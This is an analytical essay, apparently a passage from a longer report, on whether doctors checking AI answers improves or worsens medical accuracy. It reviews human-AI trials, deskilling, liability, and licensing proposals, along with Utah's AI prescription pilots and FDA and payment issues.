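| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Pairs of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they didn't always beat the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%. When identifying birds, the pair was right 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people and 73% for the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

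These experiments are good evidence for the JAMA article's rule as a general tendency, but their results varied too widely to settle what will happen in a particular clinic. The JAMA article counts at least 20 of them as medical, according to Medical Economics, so most may be from outside medicine. The latest were published within seven months of ChatGPT's release, too early to show much about doctors working with LLMs.

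The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results allowed that second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. Such errors could produce the overall pattern only if they ran mostly in one direction.

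People in such experiments may have had too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Human-AI pairs tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when participants got both feedback and an explanation from the AI, but did worse when participants got explanations without feedback. None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Doctors often don't find out that they were wrong either, so the experiments without feedback are more realistic than they first appear.

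The review of 52 clinical studies that the JAMA article cites is more directly relevant because all of its studies concern health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* says the review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. The review concluded that teams did no better than the AI alone, but the JAMA article's argument that a doctor's check harms patients requires evidence that they did worse. If the check makes no difference to accuracy, a hospital could reasonably keep it for other reasons or drop it to save money.

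There is less evidence on LLMs specifically. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without an LLM, and found only ten that qualified. In the studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians using the LLM did not always outperform it.

One small study suggests that doctors working with AI can do well at medicine's creative tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. About 85% of the ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI's draft, compared with 65% for physicians alone and 53% for AI alone. The study took place at a single center and did not measure how well families understood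 the explanations. A doctor revising a draft can improve parts of it without accepting or rejecting the whole, which may be why doctors and AI together do better at creative tasks than at choosing between options.

### The trial behind 92% against 76%

The JAMA article's clinical example of the rule is a study in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023, about half of them still in specialist training. They randomly assigned half the physicians to use GPT-4 with the usual reference works and the rest to use the reference works alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, which came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorized them.

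GPT-4's 92% is a score based on points, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. For each vignette, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers who didn't know who had written the answers gave points for each part. The final diagnosis earned at most two of the 19 points.

The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on three runs through the six vignettes, or 18 answers. Goh and colleagues estimated its lead over the control group at 16 points, but with so few answers, the true lead could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

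The 74% suggests that the physicians with GPT-4 worked almost as if they didn't have it, rather than taking an answer that scored 92% and making it worse. The researchers had given GPT-4 the whole case and a carefully developed set of instructions. The physicians had no such instructions and could ask it whatever they liked, and five of the 25 had never used it before. Many of them may never have seen an answer as good as the one the researchers got. The scoring probably also favored a system that can write out every argument in seconds over a physician who spent about nine minutes on each case.

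The trial is good evidence that giving doctors a chatbot isn't enough to improve their reasoning, but much weaker evidence about doctors who review an AI's finished answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, points out that nobody tested the proposed explanations for the lack of improvement, such as doctors asking the chatbot poor questions or sticking to their first idea. Goh and colleagues themselves warn against using the trial's results to justify AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight, partly because clinicians had selected and summarized the facts in the vignettes.

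### Better ways of working together

Some of the same researchers then tried to fix the problem. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same six vignettes to 70 other doctors, but this time they instructed GPT-4 to act as a partner. The doctor and GPT-4 each analyzed the case, and GPT-4 then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis.

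The doctors averaged 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than the doctors who used it. GPT-4's lead over doctors who used it narrowed from 16 points in the earlier trial to between two and five in this one, although its own score hardly changed. The new way of working probably explains most of the narrowing, but the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI.

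Some doctors did worse after seeing the AI's opinion. When they saw it after forming their own, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In trials of treatment decisions and live consultations, AI also improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment vignettes by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), these physicians did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports no significant difference between doctors with a live AI assistant and the AI alone, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a large difference.

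Giving physicians a stronger model didn't close the gap either. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), 101 general physicians wrote plans for questions that real doctors had sent to specialists. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI but worse than many AI systems alone. More harmful errors counted more heavily in the score, so the physicians' lower scores can't be explained only by trivial mistakes counting as much as dangerous ones. Ranji, one of the JAMA article's critics, co-authored the study.

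Physicians who used the AI had an average of only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and they often left its useful suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that physicians who had included those suggestions would have beaten both their own scores and the AI's. This is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well physicians and the AI could do together, since a physician can't know in advance which suggestions experts will later judge useful.

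The most informative experiment for the arithmetic comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, saw the answers of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

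The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). After seeing its answers, the physicians were wrong in 67 of those 644 cases (10.4%) and right in 31 of the 92 that CORA got wrong (33.7%). The second rate is about 3.2 times the first. Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, that ratio had to exceed 7 for the physicians to improve on its accuracy.

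| Experiment | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (correct answers) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

These tests all used written cases. The 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai involved real patients, but they can't show whether a doctor checking the AI helps or harms, because nobody knows how many of the physicians had read the AI's advice.

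### Distrust and too much trust

The JAMA authors blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even one known to be more accurate. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. The 75% is a share of studies and doesn't measure how often a doctor rejects good advice.

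Chanda and colleagues counted 67 cases where CORA was right and the physician ended up wrong. In 61 of them, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's. This looks like aversion but could also be ordinary disagreement, since the physicians never learned whether CORA's answers were right and so had no track record to judge it by.

Doctors can also trust AI too much. In 17 cases, a physician started with the right answer but gave it up after seeing a wrong one from CORA. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because developers add citations partly to help doctors catch errors.

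Explanations and training don't reliably keep wrong AI advice from misleading doctors. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized experiment in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and showing them visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed LLM suggestions made doctors less accurate even though they had been trained to use AI. Results were better in a lung pathology trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists were misled into adopting its error in only 12.

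In the CORA experiment, physicians lost much more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. If they had accepted CORA's correct answer in the 61 cases where they kept a wrong one, they would have scored 90.9%, higher than CORA. If they had instead rejected its wrong answer in the 17 cases where they accepted it, they would have scored 84.9%. But telling doctors to trust the AI more would probably also lead them to accept more of its errors. They need a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and how a citation looks is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

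### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling is a clinician's loss of skill at a task after relying on AI for it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward.

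A fall of six points could mean missed growths in many patients. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall. A later trial by researchers in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, says evidence is scarce on whether such software improves or erodes skill over time.

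Colonoscopy is also a physical procedure, and the JAMA article excludes those from its claim. The skill of spotting a growth on a moving image may also fade faster than the ability to reason about a diagnosis. The result is most worrying for hospitals whose AI stops working. For doctors who still have the AI, deskilling matters because it would make them worse at catching its errors. A doctor's check that helps patients today could therefore become harmful even if the AI never improved. Letting AI work alone wouldn't protect doctors' skills, since they would practice even less.

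### Chess and radiology

Chess supports the JAMA article in one respect. Chess players get prompt, unambiguous feedback from every game, so they have a much better chance than doctors of learning when to overrule a computer. Yet according to the article, strong players with computers had fallen behind computers alone by 2017. Feedback alone therefore seems unlikely to keep doctors useful forever.

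But a human checker is unusually likely to do harm in chess, because a game takes dozens of moves and one bad move can lose it. If a player spoils 1% of the computer's moves, about a third of 40-move games will contain at least one spoiled move. A doctor has fewer chances to do damage in a single diagnosis, but may have many over years of treating a chronic disease.

In chess, the player and the computer also see the same board, whereas a doctor may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest or has stopped taking a drug that the record still lists. Neither chess nor a vignette that gives the doctor and the AI the same text can show whether a person with extra information improves on a computer that reasons better. The chess comparison is therefore most relevant to work done entirely from a written record.

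The JAMA article exempts radiology because AI has no reliable lead there, but that doesn't establish that radiologists and AI do best together. In a talk summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

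For that task, at least, radiology looks much like the rest of medicine. One experiment on chest X-rays doesn't tell us how AI compares with radiologists on other scans. The JAMA article's exception for radiology may still hold for the field as a whole, but it would be safer to apply it task by task.

### Where to put the doctor

Having a doctor review every AI answer is the most familiar arrangement and the hardest to do well. Most of the answers are correct, and the doctor could wrongly change any of them. It also matters who answers first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors made better final decisions when the AI went first. When the doctor went first, the AI's suggestions were more likely to match the doctor's, even though it was told to think independently.

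Seeing a doctor's view first can make an AI's second opinion less useful just when the doctor is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases, with and without a clinician's view. When that view left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and zero for a version of Gemini 3 Pro. A simple precaution is to have the AI record its own answer before it sees the doctor's.

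Software could also combine the doctor's and the AI's opinions without giving the doctor the final decision. Berger and colleagues write that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments often beats either one alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports this for diagnosis, but notes that the study didn't cover treatment and that its results may not carry over directly to practice.

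A doctor who lowers the AI's accuracy by reviewing every case can raise it by reviewing only the cases the AI flags as uncertain. For example, suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor corrects 30% of its errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the doctor reviews every case, the number of correct answers falls to 885. If the doctor instead reviews only the 200 cases the AI is least sure about, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors, the doctor corrects 18 errors and introduces seven, so the number rises to 911.

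The gain depends on how well the AI flags its errors. If it chose the 200 cases at random, they would contain only about 20 errors, and the total would be 897. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so it would have been of little use for choosing cases. A doctor who reviews only flagged cases can also miss the most dangerous errors, which the AI makes with complete confidence and may not flag.

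X-rays may be a more promising place to start. Rajpurkar found that AI advice helped most when it was high-confidence and the radiologist was unsure, and that low-confidence advice made radiologists perform worse. He proposes that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested several ways of dividing chest X-rays between AI and nine physicians. Having the physician assist the AI was more accurate than the physician working alone for eight of the nine, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

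Splitting the work avoids much of the problem because the doctor and the AI no longer both do the same task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labor had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

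In a clinic, the doctor could examine the patient and check the record before the AI suggests a diagnosis. This would help with the most common kind of error that Wu and colleagues found. Across the AI systems they tested, more than 80% of the severe errors came from leaving out something the patient needed. A doctor who has just seen the patient has a better chance of noticing what is missing from the AI's list, or of giving the AI the missing fact beforehand, than one who only approves or rejects the list.

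The doctor could also take over when the choice depends on what the patient wants. In Wachter's example of the Alzheimer's drug, the AI could estimate the benefit and the risk, and the doctor could help the patient weigh them. A scoring system shouldn't count it as an error when a patient turns down the treatment that the AI ranked first.

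## Liability, licensing and payment

However accurate AI becomes, it will sometimes harm patients, and someone will have to be held responsible. If a trial found that AI alone made fewer mistakes than doctors using AI, that would strengthen the case for letting AI decide, but it wouldn't show whether a company can be held responsible for a decision the way a doctor is.

### Must a person answer for the decision?

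The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman think a person must answer for treatment decisions. In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records. They argue, however, that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that many patients differ from the people in the trials behind the guidelines. A doctor may have good reasons to depart from the textbook answer, but "someone must answer for that deviation", as UVA Research News quotes them.

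Parsons and Rodman argue that AI can't take over this responsibility, however accurate it becomes. They write that clinicians who know they will answer for the result weigh the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again also thinks about which choices will preserve the relationship if things go badly.

The first reason is partly about how doctors behave, and having something to lose doesn't always improve care. Doctors who fear a lawsuit sometimes order tests that protect themselves more than the patient. An AI doesn't fear lawsuits, but the company running it has money at stake, which could also influence the AI's advice. The second reason is weaker in urgent care, where many patients never see the same doctor twice.

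Their standard is also stricter than ordinary human oversight. They say ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI answers without thinking doesn't meet that standard. The argument is most persuasive when the decision depends on the patient's values, as with Wachter's Alzheimer's drug, and less so for renewing a blood pressure drug that a patient has taken safely for years.

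For routine decisions, patients mainly need compensation if something goes wrong and some assurance that it won't happen again. A company can provide both, because it can carry insurance, pay damages, lose its license and correct an error in every clinic at once. But a faulty update could also harm patients in all of those clinics. The physician Azra Bihorac raises a different objection in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). She points out that a medical board can ask a doctor to explain a choice, but when software makes the choice, the board can fine the company and has no doctor to question.

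### Who pays when AI harms a patient

American courts have had few chances to decide who is liable. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says there is little sign of liability claims building up. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes one exception, a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

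That result gives developers a reason to keep a doctor in charge even if the doctor's check makes care worse. If no doctor is involved, the developer can't pass the risk to one, although it can still try to pass it to patients through its terms of service.

The AMA wants doctors to remain central to care and to carry less of this risk. In November 2026 it called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Responsibility would fall on the product's makers and sellers, and on hospitals or insurers that required doctors to use it. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It gives the example of an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may have no way to check.

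It would be unfair to blame doctors for errors they couldn't have seen, but broad protection from liability would weaken Parsons and Rodman's case for keeping doctors in charge, because doctors would have less to lose by approving bad advice. An AMA brief from October offers a better approach. According to Nonalgorithmic, it assigns responsibility based on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. On that principle, doctors would still be liable for overlooking an obvious warning sign, but not for missing an error when they had no access to the relevant data.

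*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed tying liability to how independently the AI works. According to Medical Dialogues, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk or restricted uses. Where the AI has some autonomy in lower-risk work, its developer would be liable, including for malpractice. This division is clear enough for insurers to price the risk, but patients might still struggle to prove fault when a model's workings are opaque. One solution could be to compensate them without proof of fault, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries.

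### Two plans for licensing AI

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about who will give the best care, but they wrote a licensing plan together, with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania. JAMA published the plan, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, online on 29 April 2026, less than four months before Emanuel's essay.

Bergman explained to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, how licensing would work, using the example of a rural health center that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first take the three-step exam that American doctors take, plus any relevant specialty exams, and would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate. It would then work in the clinic like a doctor in training, with clinicians supervising it and reviewing its cases. If it did well enough over a set number of patients, it would get a license for defined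 tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

Wachter and Emanuel can both support this because the AI only has to be good enough, not better than a doctor who uses AI. Bergman's rural patients would otherwise wait weeks or drive for hours. He argues that AI can help existing doctors see more patients, but only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

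The exams would probably exclude few of today's leading models, because LLMs have done well on medical licensing questions since 2023. The supervised period matters much more, but it would have to include far more patients than AMIE's 100 in the Boston clinic to rule out rare, dangerous errors.

The other plan comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Its model state law treats the company behind the AI as a health care provider. The institute writes in *The AI Clinical Services Act* that an AI that acts like a doctor should be "licensed, insured, and regulated like a doctor". Earlier versions of the law failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the institute posted a revised version on 25 September.

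| | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the license | A new federal office, which Congress would have to create | Each state |
| First stage | Exams, then a supervised period in the clinic | A provisional license for two years |
| Standard for moving on | Adequate performance on a set number of patients | Performance at least equal to a "reasonably prudent" human provider |
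| Time limits | Renewal every one or two years | A decision within 90 days of a complete application |

If a state misses the 90-day deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. That would prevent officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, but it could also let an unsafe product through if the office is overworked. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, Utah alone had about 40 proposals for new pilots to evaluate.

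The "reasonably prudent" standard resembles the test for negligence, which is whether someone acted as a careful person would have, so it sets a minimum. An AI could meet that minimum without being better than the average doctor, let alone a doctor using the same AI, so a full license would not confirm the JAMA article's prediction. An AI with a good average score could also perform poorly in one group of patients.

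Other parts of the model law favor companies. The law would cap the damages that companies in the provisional stage owe for harms such as pain and suffering. Any rule that materially restricts what a licensed AI may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. But companies would have to carry malpractice insurance, and a patient who relied on the service would legally have a provider-patient relationship with it.

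On 13 October, the AMA published its own framework for AI that takes on clinical functions. It also uses the word "licensure", but only to mean permission for an AI to work in a defined clinical role. This is similar to the limited license that Bergman describes. Both would let a regulator approve an AI for one job without treating it as a doctor.

### What Utah has tried

Utah already allows a chatbot to renew prescriptions for state residents. Doctronic has run the service since January 2026 under the state's regulatory sandbox, which lets officials set aside particular state rules so that a company can test a product. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. The chatbot looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it or transfers the patient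 to one of the company's doctors. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterward. The system then works alone unless its rules require a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that doctors check 10% of cases and then a random sample in the later phases. Seven months into the partnership, doctors were still reviewing every request.

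In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic's more widely quoted figure of 97% includes renewals approved by either the first or a second doctor. The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a clinician, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. It therefore seems to have made more unnecessary referrals than inappropriate renewals, and unnecessary referrals are the safer error. But all of these reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

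Newer data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project are less favorable. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September, though some of the others may have come from people who gave up or needed a doctor. Ten volunteer clinicians now review the company's results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns.

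Doctronic also reports no adverse events. But it has completed fewer than 600 renewals, so even if one renewal in 500 caused serious harm, there would be at least a 30% chance of no cases so far. Patients might also not report harm. And because doctors were approving the renewals for at least most of this time, the safety record is weak evidence of how safe renewals would be without them.

The main medical dispute is about which patient information the AI can access. Writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, researchers from several universities noted that some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use. They found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can access the results. The Utah Department of Commerce had defended the arrangement in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), arguing that telehealth doctors also renew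 prescriptions without a patient's full records.

Utah is right that AI shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than human doctors do. But a telehealth doctor who renews levothyroxine without a recent blood test isn't a very good standard. The state could require a recent result for the few drugs that need one. The state's slides for the medical board include better access to records among the changes to the pilot, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several drugs have come off the pilot's list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

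Doctors had little say at first. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor, and the head of the medical licensing board said its members learned of the launch from the news. Eleven of them asked Utah to halt the program. The state did not, but has since set up a working group with the board and an advisory group that includes clinicians and Mello.

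*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reported that the state had also allowed the company Nolla Health to use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. The system can only choose from treatment plans approved beforehand and does not handle severe acne, so it is closer to the insulin assistant than to an LLM that chooses treatments freely.

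Utah seems to have become stricter about liability between its agreement with Doctronic and its later one with Nolla. Researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied that a physician-patient relationship existed. The company has malpractice insurance, and the state says the terms have changed to clarify liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from limiting its liability for harm from its AI's outputs.

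### What the FDA is considering

A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The same question applies to Doctronic, whose executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the agency. The executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

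The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. If a program looks for one disease in one kind of scan, a company can check its results against known answers. An LLM that talks to patients can face almost any medical question, so its results in one use are weaker evidence of how well it will do in another. In August 2026, in the same week as the JAMA article, the agency issued a discussion paper in which it considered assessing generative AI devices much as doctors are assessed, Owens reported.

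The paper did not change any rules. In mid-November, the FDA was still weighing whether it needed a new framework for AI devices, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Even a good framework would leave gaps, because the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device, and clearing a product doesn't settle who pays for its use or for the harm its mistakes cause.

### Why insurers have no way to pay

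American payment rules are written for care provided by a clinician. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, pays doctors and other listed professionals, such as nurse practitioners. It bases the fee for a visit partly on the clinician's time and effort, and many private insurers use the same billing codes. An AI is not on the list, so nobody can bill for a consultation with AI alone. Such a consultation also has no obvious price, because it uses no clinician's time.

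Medicare pays for some AI that works without a doctor's interpretation, such as software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. But it pays for this as a test that a clinic carries out. A visit in which software takes the history, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment doesn't fit that category.

If AI companies received a doctor's fee for each visit, they could profit by encouraging people to have many consultations, because each extra one costs very little to provide. The Cicero Institute proposes making payment for good results the default. That could work for high blood pressure, which is easy to measure, but it would be harder for diagnosis. Companies could also earn more by signing up people who were likely to stay healthy.

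Doctronic avoids the problem by charging patients directly. Even if all 2,317 requests had brought in the $4 fee, revenue would have been less than $10,000 over nine months. That is enough for a small pilot whose costs the company covers, but not for a trial with tens of thousands of patients.

### Which arrangement would break the circle

Emanuel describes a deadlock in which tests and rules are each delayed until the other is in place. Utah has already partly broken it by letting AI companies start before they have proved that their systems are better than doctors. Because Utah's pilots have no comparison group, they can reveal obvious dangers and show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not whether patients would have done better with a doctor who used it.

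The Cicero Institute's law would spread the same approach to more states and add a way to get paid. It could easily lead to wide use without much reliable evidence, because the standard is modest and a company could start on the basis of its own sworn statement. The AMA's liability policy would protect doctors and require developers to buy insurance. That might make hospitals more willing to join trials, but the policy wouldn't itself start any.

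Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's plan is better designed to produce evidence before the AI is in general use, and clinicians would check the AI's work while that evidence was being gathered. But the plan depends on Congress and could take years.

Adding a randomized trial to a state sandbox would be the quickest way to break the circle. Utah could ask companies to compare AI alone with doctors using the same AI and to publish the results. For blood pressure drugs, this might take only a few months. Nolla's liability clause would protect the patients, and a research grant or an insurer could cover the cost until payment rules changed.

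Utah officials have listed structured clinical trials among the long-term models they are considering. Under Nolla's agreement, the state's AI office can change the company's plan if all parties sign, so a trial might not need a new state law. The FDA could still decide that the software is a device and require its own permission first.
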